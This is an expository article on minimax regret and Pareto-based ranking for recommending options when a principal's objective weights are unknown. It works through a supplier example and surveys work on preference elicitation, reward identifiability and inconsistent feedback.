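# Minimax Regret and Pareto-Based Ranking When a Principal's Objective Weights Are Unknown

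## Choosing for someone whose priorities are unknown

Minimax regret and Pareto-based ranking are methods of choosing for someone whose priorities are only partly known. Economists, decision analysts and computer scientists use them when an assistant, human or software, has to recommend something to a principal (the person or group the choice is for) who cares about several objectives. Minimax regret considers how far each option could fall short of the best available one under any priorities the principal might have, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Pareto-based ranking discards an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and leaves the principal to choose among the rest.

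These methods are needed because objectives conflict. For example, an operator who keeps a lake high for the irrigation season raises the risk of floods on its shores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show how hard it would be to write down every stakeholder's preferences in advance. Even a small purchase can involve such a conflict. Suppose a principal has five proposals from suppliers, ranked by three scoring models. One model counts only price and ranks proposal A first, another counts only reliability and ranks B first, and a third counts both equally and ranks C first. The models use the same price and reliability scores for each proposal but weight them differently. Only the principal can decide how much reliability to give up for a lower price. Since the principal has never stated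 this, the assistant has only the principal's past choices to go on.

### The terms and a worked example

Write $x_i$ for the score of option $x$ on objective $i$, with higher always better. Weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that say how much each objective counts for the principal:

$$w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

A weighted sum turns an option's scores into one number, which is the most common form of scalarization (the general name for any such conversion):

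$$S(x,w) = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

With two objectives, a single weight $w$ on low cost is enough, because reliability gets the remaining $1-w$. The five proposals have the following scores out of ten.

| Proposal | Low cost | Reliability | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | $1+8w$ | $w \ge 4/7$ |
| B | 1 | 9 | $9-8w$ | $w \le 4/9$ |
| C | 6 | 5 | $5+w$ | $4/9 \le w \le 4/7$ |
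| D | 3 | 6 | $6-3w$ | never |
| E | 5 | 4 | $4+w$ | never |

C, the compromise, wins on only about an eighth of the range. D and E never win, but for different reasons. An option is dominated when another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. In symbols, $y$ dominates $x$ when

$$y_i \ge x_i \ \text{for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad y_j > x_j \ \text{for some } j.$$

C dominates E, being both cheaper and more reliable, so no sensible principal would want E while C is on offer. Nothing dominates D. Only B is more reliable than D, and B costs more. That makes D Pareto-optimal, which means that no option in the available set $X$ dominates it:

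$$\text{there is no } y \in X \text{ that dominates } x.$$

A Pareto-optimal option is supported if at least one set of weights makes it the best in a weighted sum:

$$\text{for some } w, \quad S(x,w) \ge S(y,w) \ \text{for all } y \in X.$$

A, B and C are supported, but D isn't, because a lottery that picks B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4 averages 3 on cost and 7.4 on reliability, which beats D. Any weighted sum therefore ranks B or C above D. But a principal who has to use a single supplier doesn't get that average, and might want the cheapest supplier with a reliability of at least 6, which is D. No weighted sum expresses this preference, and Hayes and colleagues give this kind of case as one reason to look at the whole Pareto-optimal set when it's uncertain how the principal combines objectives.

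Weights also depend on the scale of the scores. If someone rescored cost out of 100, the same principal would need a different $w$ to express the same priorities. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) deals with this by rescaling each attribute's values to run from 0 to 1 before attaching weights.

Now add one piece of behaviour. Some time ago the principal took an option that scored (7,3), cost first, over one that scored (3,7). If the principal chooses by weighted sum, then $3+4w \ge 7-4w$, so $w$ is at least 1/2. The consistent set holds all the weights that fit what the principal has chosen and answered so far:

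$$W = \{\,w : S(a,w) \ge S(b,w) \ \text{for every observed choice of } a \text{ over } b\,\}.$$

Here $W$ runs from 1/2 to 1, so B can no longer be the best proposal. It is still Pareto-optimal, because dominance does not depend on the weights. C is best if $w$ is below 4/7, and A is best if it is above.

Regret measures how much a choice gives away if the weights are $w$. It is the score of the best available option minus the score of the option chosen:

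$$R(x,w) = \max_{y \in X} S(y,w) - S(x,w).$$

At $w = 0.8$, for instance, A scores 7.4 and C scores 5.8, so choosing C carries a regret of 1.6. The assistant doesn't know $w$, so it can look at the largest regret an option could have anywhere in the consistent set, its max regret, and pick the option for which that figure is smallest:

$$MR(x,W) = \max_{w \in W} R(x,w), \qquad x^* \in \arg\min_{x \in X} MR(x,W).$$

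The rule on the right is minimax regret, which requires the size of score differences to be meaningful. An assistant that knew only the order in which a principal ranks options could still say that one "may be preferred" to another. But Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) observe in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* that it couldn't tell how much the principal might lose from a wrong recommendation, or whether another question would be worth asking.

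### Five responses and what each needs to know

A is better under some of the remaining weights and C under others, so there is no single best proposal to pick. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that once dominated actions are eliminated, a decision maker can defend a policy choice as reasonable but not as optimal. The available methods for choosing differ mainly in how much they require the assistant to know.

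The simplest method is to guess the weights. The assistant needs one number per objective and can't tell how good the numbers are. In the example, a guess of 0.55 gives C and a guess of 0.60 gives A, and it is hard to justify choosing one guess over the other. Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers do this when they build automated agents. They assign rewards and penalties, watch what the system does, and adjust until the behaviour looks acceptable. This process tries only a few of the possible weightings and can stop far from the one the principal would have wanted. It also leaves the trade-off to the engineers, who have no particular authority to make it.

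Averaging over a prior requires a probability distribution over the weights. The assistant computes each option's expected score and chooses the option with the highest. This is simple for weighted sums because the score is linear in $w$, so only the average weight matters. If every value from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 3/4, so A scores 7 and C scores 5.75. With an average below 4/7, the assistant would choose C instead. If the assistant has good evidence about what principals of this kind usually want, averaging uses it, which is a serious argument for the method. Boutilier and colleagues doubt that such priors are easy to obtain for a wide range of users. They add that a recommendation which is nearly optimal on average is "of cold comfort" to the user for whom it goes badly wrong, and report that procurement clients wanted a guarantee about how much money they might be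 giving up.

Guarding against the worst case requires only the consistent set, with no probabilities on it. People often confuse the two well-known ways to do this. Maximin picks the option whose lowest possible score is highest, while minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. For weights from 1/2 to 1, maximin picks C, which never scores below 5.5, but minimax regret picks A, whose max regret is 0.5, compared with 3 for C. Max regret is useful even to someone who prefers to average, because expected regret can't exceed it under any prior on $W$.

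An assistant can also show the principal a set of options instead of choosing one itself. It needs only the scores to find the Pareto-optimal options, so it can start before the principal has revealed any preferences. In the example, it would drop E and show A, B, C and D. If it trusts the weighted sum and the one observed choice, it can cut the list to A and C. In what Hayes and colleagues call the decision support scenario, the principal picks from the set, and the weights stay implicit in that choice. This method requires the principal's attention, and with many objectives the Pareto-optimal set is often too large to read through.

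Alternatively, the assistant can ask the principal. This requires a principal who will answer and questions whose answers narrow the consistent set. A and C are three points apart on cost and four on reliability, so one question would be enough here: would you give up four points of reliability for three points of low cost? If the principal says yes, $w$ is at least 4/7 and A is the best proposal; otherwise C is. Real problems usually take more than one question, and *UCP-Networks* has a rule for when to stop. The assistant keeps asking until max regret falls below a threshold, or until no remaining question is likely to bring an improvement worth the burden of answering it.

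In practice, analysts combine these responses. In *Preference Programming*, Salo and Hämäläinen review weighting models that work with incomplete information. They find that models across the field use a set of admissible weights, recommendations from dominance and decision rules, and repeated rounds of exploring what the decision maker prefers.

### From Savage's criterion to unknown weights

Worst-case reasoning of this kind began in statistics, where the unknown was the state of the world. Abraham Wald, a founder of statistical decision theory, asked how to act when one can't credibly assign probabilities to the possible states. In a 1950 book, he studied the act with the smallest worst-case loss. *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951), a review of that book, proposed measuring an act's loss in each state relative to the best act available in that state. A state in which every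 option does badly then no longer counts against any particular option.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the name "regret" to the mathematician John Milnor, also in 1951, and notes that Savage claimed "little or no originality" for the idea. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, which first appeared in 1954, Savage (1972) used the word "loss" because he found "regret" too "charged with emotion" and thought it would mislead people into supposing that the decision maker always learns the loss. He had called Wald's criterion "ultrapessimistic" in the review, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts. In *Foundations*, he complained that readers were now making the same charge against the regret version because they confused a shortfall from the best act with a low income.

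Savage didn't think the rule could be defended in general, and he gave a good counterexample. Someone offers you an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same largest loss, so the minimax rule recommends tossing a coin. Any reader in 1954 would have been glad to bet against obsolescence. The rule makes no use of what you know about engines unless you can state it as a hard limit on what is possible. Savage found it acceptable in a narrower class of cases, roughly those where the most you can lose by following it is small compared with what you might lose by acting otherwise, in states that aren't far-fetched. He thought such cases were common in practice, because an easy observation can often reduce the largest possible loss.

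For decades afterwards, the criterion was applied to uncertainty about the world. Analysts who faced uncertainty about preferences used imprecisely specified multiattribute utility theory (ISMAUT), which placed linear constraints on the weights, identified the Pareto-optimal decisions, and usually kept tightening the constraints until one decision was provably best. ISMAUT had no general rule for choosing if the principal stopped answering questions before that point. In 2001, *UCP-Networks* provided one by applying minimax regret to unknown weights, as Savage had applied it to unknown states of the world. Its procedure finds the minimax-regret action with one linear program for each ordered pair of actions, so it can make a recommendation at any stage of the questioning. Two years later, Wang and Boutilier remarked in a footnote to *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret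 Decision Criterion* that the decision analysis literature appeared not to have considered this use of regret. That literature had come close with Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (2001), which used dominance and decision rules to turn imprecise judgments about the ratios between weights into recommendations.

Bayesians had long objected to minimax regret on the grounds that decision makers might as well write down their own probabilities for the states of the world. That advice is harder to follow when a system is uncertain about what somebody else wants, which is how Boutilier and colleagues frame the problem. Savage's bet still has a counterpart in this setting. If an assistant knows that nearly all its past principals cared mostly about price, it discards that knowledge when it applies plain minimax regret to the next one. But the assistant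 can also gather observations easily by asking the principal questions. In their experiments, Boutilier and colleagues found that relatively few queries reduced max regret to very low levels, often to the point where the recommended option was provably the best one.

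## What past choices reveal about the weights, and what they leave open

The usefulness of a guarantee about max regret depends on how an assistant builds the consistent set from the principal's past choices. If the set leaves out the principal's actual weights, the guarantee doesn't apply to them. If the set is much larger than it needs to be, the guarantee holds but is too weak to help anyone choose.

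### How a choice becomes a constraint

If a principal who chooses by weighted sum takes option $a$ over option $b$, then

$$\sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i) \ge 0.$$

The assistant knows the scores, so the principal's choice of $a$ over $b$ gives a linear inequality in the weights. The weights that make $a$ and $b$ tie form a plane through the origin, and the principal's weights lie on $a$'s side of it. A choice from a menu of $n$ options gives $n-1$ of these inequalities, one for each option the principal passed over.

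Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, build the consistent set this way from an expert's decisions, such as the routes of an experienced delivery driver. Every plane passes through the origin, so the region where all the inequalities hold is a cone, meaning that any positive multiple of weights that fit also fits. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one reduces the cone to a flat-sided slice called a polytope, which is an interval for two objectives and a polygon for three.

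For example, if delivery speed is added to cost and reliability, the possible weights fill a triangle with one corner for each objective. The principal takes (7,3,5) over (3,7,5), so cost weighs at least as much as reliability. Later the principal takes (5,7,3) over (5,3,7), so reliability weighs at least as much as speed. These two choices leave a triangle with a sixth of the original area and corners at (1,0,0), (1/2,1/2,0) and (1/3,1/3,1/3). The corners are enough to find the range of any weighted sum. For instance, speed's weight is 0, 0 and 1/3 at the three corners, so it can't be more than a third.

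A principal may also say that two options are equally good. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) allows this answer. The answer turns the inequality into an equation, so if the principal makes no mistakes, the weights must lie on the plane itself.

### Demonstrations and comparisons of behaviour

The same construction works for reward functions. In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function $r$ gives a number to each action in each state at each time step. A trajectory $\omega$ is one run of behaviour, and its return $G$ is the total reward along the way. Let $d^\omega$ be a list with a 1 for every combination of state, action and time step that the trajectory passes through and a 0 for every other. Then

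$$G(\omega;r) = \sum_k d^\omega_k\, r_k.$$

This is a weighted sum in which the visits are the scores and the rewards are the weights. A policy $\pi$ can produce many trajectories, so its expected return $J^\pi(r)$ uses the probability of each visit in place of the ones and zeros. A principal's preference for one trajectory or policy over another again gives a linear inequality. A demonstration gives many inequalities at once, because if an expert's policy $E$ is optimal, it does at least as well as every other policy, as if the expert had chosen it from a menu of all possible policies.

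*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the set of rewards that fit each kind of evidence. This "feasible set" plays the same role as the consistent set.

| Evidence | What the observer assumes | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The expert is optimal | $J^E(r) = \max_\pi J^\pi(r)$ |
| Demonstration | The expert is within $t$ of optimal | $J^E(r) \ge \max_\pi J^\pi(r) - t$ |
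| Demonstration | The expert maximizes return plus a bonus for acting randomly | $E$ is the best policy once the bonus is included |
| Two trajectories | The principal likes the second at least as much | $G(\omega_1;r) \le G(\omega_2;r)$ |
| Two trajectories | The principal picks the first with known probability $q$, which depends on the gap in return | $G(\omega_1;r) - G(\omega_2;r) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ |
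| Two policies | The principal likes the second at least as much | $J^{\pi_1}(r) \le J^{\pi_2}(r)$ |
| Two policies | The principal picks the first with known probability $q$, which depends on the gap in expected return | $J^{\pi_1}(r) - J^{\pi_2}(r) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ |

The rows with a probability come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose the better option more reliably as the gap between the options widens. These rows give an equation instead of an inequality, but an observer would have to see the same comparison many times to estimate $q$. With several pieces of evidence, the rewards that fit are those in all of the sets. If any reward besides the true one fits, the true reward is only partially identifiable.

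### Why many weights survive

Past choices can't reveal the overall scale of the weights, because a principal who multiplied every weight by ten would make the same choices. This ambiguity is harmless, and analysts settle it by convention. Vayanos and colleagues list three options: keep every weight between −1 and 1, make non-negative weights sum to one, or give a benchmark option a score of exactly one. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues note that without such a rule, setting every weight to zero fits any data, because every option then ties.

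The convention for scaling the weights does affect regret, however. Doubling the weights doubles every regret, so two assistants with the same evidence but different conventions can compute different max regrets. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses both weights that sum to one and weights of unit length. It shows that an estimate accurate to within $\varepsilon$ under one convention may be accurate only to within $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ under the other, where $d$ is the number of objectives.

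A more serious problem is that the menu limits how much a choice can reveal about the weights. In the earlier example, A is the best of the five proposals for any weight on cost from 4/7 to 1, so picking A a thousand times from that menu reveals no more than picking it once. Choosing C over E reveals nothing, because C dominates E. This matters only when the menu changes. A new supplier that scores 9.5 on cost and 0 on reliability would beat A only if the weight on cost is above 2/3, and the thousand choices of A don't show whether it is.

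An assistant that can ask questions may get around this by asking about options that aren't available. Vayanos and colleagues keep the options they ask about separate from those they may recommend. Zilberstein and colleagues ask about hypothetical outcomes. They want the weights themselves because a good estimate of them can be used for other menus, whereas a regret bound for one menu generally doesn't apply to another.

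More data also doesn't help when two objectives always move together. If the more reliable supplier in every past pair of proposals was also faster by the same number of points, each inequality contains only the sum of the weights on reliability and speed. From enough such choices, an assistant might learn that cost has a weight of exactly 1/2, but not how the other 1/2 is divided. If the principal then has to choose between a reliable but slow supplier scoring (5,9,1) and a fast but unreliable one scoring (5,1,9), either could be better by as much as four points, and the past choices don't show which.

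To identify the weights in a linear model, the differences between the compared options have to span the feature space. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe this as the usual condition, then study a harder problem where the scores on each objective are also unknown. Their principal may answer that two trajectories are incomparable, and is more likely to as the gains and losses across objectives spread further apart. Under their model, a rich enough set of comparisons identifies the total over all objectives but not the individual objectives. With two objectives, the observer can't tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers.

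Some video apps make recommendations using personal weights on images, sound and text, on the theory that people differ in which of these they care about. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of this idea on the same underlying model and compared them with a single set of weights for everybody. On three short-video datasets, the shared weights raised accuracy at ranking pairs of videos by 1.9, 3.6 and 3.5 percentage points over a model that ignored content. No personalized version beat the shared weights on every dataset and measure, and the few gains were below 0.9 points. Zheng and colleagues blame the feedback, which was the fraction of each video that a user watched. That fraction doesn't show whether the images or the caption held the user's attention, so the model can't divide the credit between them.

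The audit also showed that personal weights can seem to match their users when they don't. In one version, swapping weights between users cut accuracy by 4.64 points, as it would if the weights matched their users, but that version still did 0.69 points worse than the shared weights. It computed the weights from the same user profile that it used for everything else. When Zheng and colleagues gave the weights a separate profile, the effect of swapping them almost vanished. They also planted artificial preferences in the data to check that their method could find real ones, and it found stronger preferences more reliably. The weakest were barely detectable on one dataset (0.57, where chance is 0.5), so the audit could have missed small differences between users.

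### How many comparisons it takes

Even well-chosen questions can reveal only so much each. Zilberstein and colleagues prove a lower bound by counting possible answers. Their algorithm has to estimate $d$ weights closely enough that the score of any option of unit length is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Among all possible weights there are at least $c(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ points, for some constant $c$, so far apart that no single estimate is good enough for two of them. A comparison has three possible answers, one for each option and one for a tie, so $Q$ comparisons can produce at most $3^Q$ different records. With fewer records than points, two points would share a record and the algorithm would fail on at least one of them. Therefore

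$$3^Q \ge c\,(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q = \Omega\big(d\log(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Omega$ means that $Q$ grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. Each extra decimal place of precision adds about 2.1 comparisons to the bound for each of the $d-1$ free weights.

The bound assumes a weighted sum, error-free answers and an algorithm that succeeds for every possible set of weights and can ask about any hypothetical options. An assistant that has only a record of past choices will usually need more choices than the bound, because nobody designed those menus to be informative. The lower bound is fairly realistic. Zilberstein and colleagues cite an existing algorithm that needs on the order of $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, and their own method took about 40 questions per person in a heart-transplant survey with six objectives.

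The problem is much harder if preferences aren't a weighted sum but merely monotone, meaning that more of any objective never makes an outcome worse. Zilberstein and colleagues show that finding the best outcome for two people with such preferences can take a number of bits of communication that is exponential in $d$. In their construction, each outcome does equally well on exactly half of the objectives and scores zero on the rest, which gives 20 outcomes for six objectives and 184,756 for twenty. Each person may approve of any subset of these outcomes. Finding one that both approve of means finding an overlap between two arbitrary subsets, and by a standard result this takes communication proportional to the number of these outcomes.

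The result covers protocols that find an exact optimum with probability at least 2/3, and it depends on there being two people. A single principal could name an outcome they approve of, so the result doesn't prove that serving one person is this hard. It helps explain why researchers accept the weighted sum despite its limits.

### How much the remaining doubt matters

An assistant may not need to know the weights exactly. Lazzati and Metelli measure how much the remaining uncertainty matters for a particular use, which they describe by a set of possible outputs $x$ and a loss $L(r,x)$ that the assistant would suffer if $r$ were the true reward. If $\mathcal R$ contains all the rewards that fit the evidence, the uninformativeness of the evidence for that use is

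$$\mathcal I = \min_x \max_{r\in\mathcal R} L(r,x).$$

$\mathcal I$ is the smallest loss that the assistant can guarantee not to exceed. When the output is a policy and the loss is its shortfall from the best policy, $\mathcal I$ is the minimax regret. Other uses include imitating an expert, planning under a cost limit, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and learning the reward for its own sake.

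In the supplier example, the uninformativeness of a past choice depends on what the assistant uses it for. The choice showed only that the weight on cost is between 1/2 and 1. If the assistant has to choose between B and C, the uninformativeness is zero, because C is better at every weight in that range. If it has to choose among all five proposals, the uninformativeness is 0.5, the maximum regret of A. If it has to estimate the weight, the uninformativeness is 0.25, the largest possible error from guessing 3/4.

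Earlier work applied the stricter test of whether all the rewards that fit the evidence are equivalent for the intended use. A failed test did not show how bad the consequences might be. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most reward-learning methods include no check at all and treat an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence as the true one.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the difference with a small simulation. A driver on a three-lane road passes balls, squares and triangles, which a principal named Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A learner that doesn't know these values has to estimate how much more Alice would value a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left, over five steps. The correct answer is 0.39. The learner gets one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, all consistent with Alice's values.

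Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds the smallest and largest answers that any remaining reward would give, $m$ and $M$, and reports the midpoint:

$$\hat x = \frac{M+m}{2}, \qquad \mathcal I = \frac{M-m}{2}.$$

Here $m=-0.62$ and $M=1.02$, so the estimate is 0.20 and can't be off by more than 0.82. It was off by 0.19. A method that picks an arbitrary reward from the set could give a value at one end of the range when the true value is at the other, an error of about 1.64. This maximum error is twice as large for any such range, because the estimate is the midpoint. The range includes zero, so after six pieces of feedback the learner still can't tell which of the two policies Alice prefers.

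The simulation gave Rob-ReL exact knowledge of the policies and the environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can also work from estimates, and that the number of samples and computing steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies every constraint by some margin. They note that when the goal is to learn the reward itself, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error may not fit the evidence.

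### When the model of choosing is wrong

All these constraints depend on an assumption about how the principal chooses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two common assumptions lead to opposite conclusions. A vehicle loses a point for every move and gains one for each coin and fifty for reaching a goal, and people compare two short clips of its driving. Someone who adds up the points in each clip prefers the one with the higher total. Someone who looks at how far each decision fell short of the best available one prefers the clip with flawless driving, even if it has fewer points. An observer who assumes the wrong rule will infer the wrong rewards from the principal's answer. A third rule, for cases where luck plays a part, counts the points in a clip plus any change in the vehicle's prospects.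 Unlike the second rule, it gives credit for a lucky outcome.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond by changing how people answer. Showing people the totals a rule uses, or training them to apply the rule, made their answers follow it closely. But the totals come from the true reward, so they would not be available in practice. Rewording the question is easier, but it had significant effects only for some rules in some settings.

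Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. An explanation fits if $p(R)$ equals the observed policy. For any reward function, some planner fits, though it may be very irrational. For example, if the principal who chose (7,3) over (3,7) picks whatever has the higher weighted sum, the weight on cost is at least 1/2. If the principal instead picks whatever has the lower weighted sum, the weight is at most 1/2, and B may be the best proposal after all.

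Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out the perverse one. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A perfectly rational planner rewarded for doing whatever the person does is also short to describe. Explanations like these are about as short as any that fit, and a realistic account of a person's values and biases would probably be longer.

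They conclude that an observer has to add normative assumptions that behaviour can't supply. Most people who reply accept this but dispute how strong the assumptions have to be. The supplier example already assumes that higher scores are never worse, so choosing E over C would reveal a perverse principal. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's biases from data. They still needed either some tasks where the reward was known or an assumption that the person was close to optimal. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the approximate planner that made learning possible lost more accuracy than this gained. Every explanation that fits a policy predicts the same behaviour, so an assistant doesn't need to choose between them if it only has to predict the principal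 in familiar situations, but it does if it is supposed to improve on the principal's own choices.

Biases can stay hidden even when the observer knows a great deal about how they work. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. The user learns from experience by a standard Bayesian method but may misperceive the results, noticing a success with probability $u$ and mistaking a failure for a success with probability $v$. An option with true success rate $\mu$ then seems to the user to have the rate

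$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose two options succeed 20% and 70% of the time, and the user has $u=0.9$ and $v=0.3$. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 42% and 72% of the time. Someone who sees only the actions can't do better than guessing which of the two users they are watching, however long they watch. The proof assumes that both users start with the same beliefs and use the same learning rule, and that the observer sees neither the results nor the true success rates. An observer who knew the true rates could usually tell the two users apart.

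Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which users discount bad results from options they already believe in. Such a user can, with some probability, stay with an inferior option forever, so a long run of identical choices doesn't prove a preference. Whether passive observation can detect this bias is an open question, but an observer can detect it by making the user's favoured option fail enough times in a row. An unbiased user then leaves the option, while a biased user who was already confident probably stays, so the observer can detect the bias from the next choice with as small a chance of error as they want. This method requires deliberately spoiling the user's results, and it doesn't always work for a fixed misperception, because if $v=0$, biased and unbiased users see the same string of failures and react in the same way.

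### When no weights fit

People also contradict themselves. Suppose the principal who chose (7,3) over (3,7), which requires a weight on cost of at least 1/2, later chooses (3,8) over (7,5), which requires a weight of at most 3/7. No weight meets both conditions, so the consistent set is empty and max regret is undefined.

The simplest repair is an error margin. Zilberstein and colleagues let the chosen option score up to $\delta$ less than the rejected one:

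$$S(a,w) \ge S(b,w) - \delta.$$

In the example, the smallest margin that makes the two choices consistent is 4/15 of a point, at a weight of 7/15. With a wider margin, more weights fit both choices.

Vayanos and colleagues instead give each answer its own error $\varepsilon_k$ and limit the total:

$$\sum_k \varepsilon_k \le \Gamma.$$

This lets one doubtful answer use most of the budget while the others stay exact. The two choices above need a budget of at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the whole budget goes to the second choice and the weight must be 1/2. With a budget of 1, the consistent set runs from 3/8 to 4/7. B, which the first choice had ruled out, becomes a candidate again because it is the best proposal for any weight up to 4/9. If the errors come from random noise of known size, Vayanos and colleagues set the budget in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. A budget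 that is too small can still leave the set empty.

Bertsimas and O'Hair had earlier limited the number of wrong answers instead of their size. Vayanos and colleagues object that this lets a principal be wrong by any amount, while real errors should mostly occur when two options are close. Their objection is reasonable for a careful principal, but less so for one who misreads a question or clicks the wrong button, since a single slip on an easy question could use up all the error that a limit on size allows.

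Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues look for a single weight vector that predicts an expert's decisions, rather than a range of weights to guard against. When the choices are consistent, they pick the vector furthest in angle from the boundary of the cone, because small errors in the data are least likely to exclude it. When the choices conflict, they allow each inequality to fail by some amount and minimize the average failure plus a penalty that discourages extreme weights. This always gives an answer, but an assistant would still need a set of weight vectors around it to compute max regret.

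None of these repairs shows whether the principal occasionally slipped or the model is wrong. For example, the principal who wants the cheapest supplier with a reliability of at least 6 picks D from the five proposals. No weights fit even this one choice, because preferring D to B requires a weight on cost of at least 3/5 and preferring D to C requires a weight of at most 1/4. Allowing a margin of 7/9 of a point removes the contradiction, and the assistant concludes that the principal gives cost a weight of 4/9. From then on the assistant will recommend B or C, even though the principal made no mistake in choosing D.

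## How minimax regret selects one option

An assistant that trusts its set of consistent weights still has to recommend one option. For each option, minimax regret finds the rival and the weights in that set that make the option fall furthest short of the rival. It then selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

### From pairs of options to a recommendation

Boutilier and colleagues define the rule in three steps. They start with the pairwise max regret, which is the most a principal could lose by getting option $x$ instead of one particular rival $y$:

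$$PMR(x,y,W) = \max_{w \in W}\,\big[S(y,w) - S(x,w)\big].$$

It helps to imagine an opponent who sees the assistant's choice and then picks whichever weights in $W$ favour $y$ most. If the opponent can pick the rival too, the result is the max regret of $x$. The assistant picks the option for which this is smallest:

$$MR(x,W) = \max_{y \in X} PMR(x,y,W), \qquad MMR(W) = \min_{x \in X} MR(x,W).$$

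In the example with five supplier proposals, the weight $w$ on low cost can be anywhere from 0 to 1 before the principal has made any choices. The pairwise max regrets are then as follows.

| Chosen | Rival A | Rival B | Rival C | Rival D | Rival E | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
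| E | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The rule picks C. C's worst case is a principal who cares only about reliability, for whom B scores 9 and C scores 5. The −1 in C's row means that C beats E by a point at every weight. Max regret can't be negative, because every option has a regret of zero against itself. An option with a max regret of zero is best for every weight in $W$.

The principal's one observed choice, of (7,3) over (3,7), raises the lower end of the range to 1/2. The max regrets are then 0.5 for A, 8 for B, 3 for C, 6 for D and 4 for E, so the rule picks A. A's max regret drops so far because the choice rules out the principals who would regret A most, those who care mainly about reliability. B's stays at 8 because its worst case, a principal who cares only about cost, is still possible. Learning more about the weights can't raise any option's max regret, because the maximum is then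 taken over fewer possible weights.

### Why the corners are enough

The table needed only two values of $w$, 0 and 1, although the range contains infinitely many. To see why, write regret as

$$R(x,w) = \max_{y \in X} \sum_i w_i (y_i - x_i).$$

For each rival $y$ the sum is linear in the weights, and the largest of several linear functions is convex. Now take any weights $w$ in $W$. Since $W$ is a polytope, $w$ is an average of its corners $v_1,\dots,v_m$, with some shares $\lambda_k$ that sum to one. Convexity gives

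$$R(x,w) \le \sum_k \lambda_k R(x,v_k) \le \max_k R(x,v_k).$$

So an option's regret reaches its maximum at a corner of $W$. C's regret, for example, is $4-9w$ up to $w=4/9$, zero from there to $4/7$, and $7w-4$ after that, so its maximum is at one of the two ends.

With two objectives there are only two corners to check, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. If each of 20 unknown values has its own lower and upper bound, the consistent set has $2^{20}$ corners, or just over a million. Practical methods therefore search for the worst corner instead of listing them all.

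### What the figure guarantees

Suppose the principal's true weights $w^*$ are in $W$ and the assistant recommends the minimax-regret option $x^*$. It follows directly from the definitions that, for every available option $y$,

$$S(y,w^*) - S(x^*,w^*) \le MMR(W).$$

In the example, the principal might prefer C to A, but by no more than half a point. This guarantee holds for each possible principal individually, but it depends on which options are on the menu and how the scores are scaled.

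A small figure doesn't show that the assistant has learned the weights. A, for instance, has zero regret if $w$ could be anything from 4/7 to 1. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* makes this point and describes a case in which small regret does pin the weights down. Let the true weights $u$ and the estimate $\hat u$ both have unit length, and let the menu contain every non-negative option of unit length. The best option for $u$ is then $u$ itself, so a principal who gets $\hat u$ instead has a regret of

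$$1 - u\cdot\hat u = \tfrac12\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2.$$

If regret is below $\varepsilon^2/2$ for all the weights that remain possible, the estimate must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true weights. This result assumes options in every direction, which real menus rarely have.

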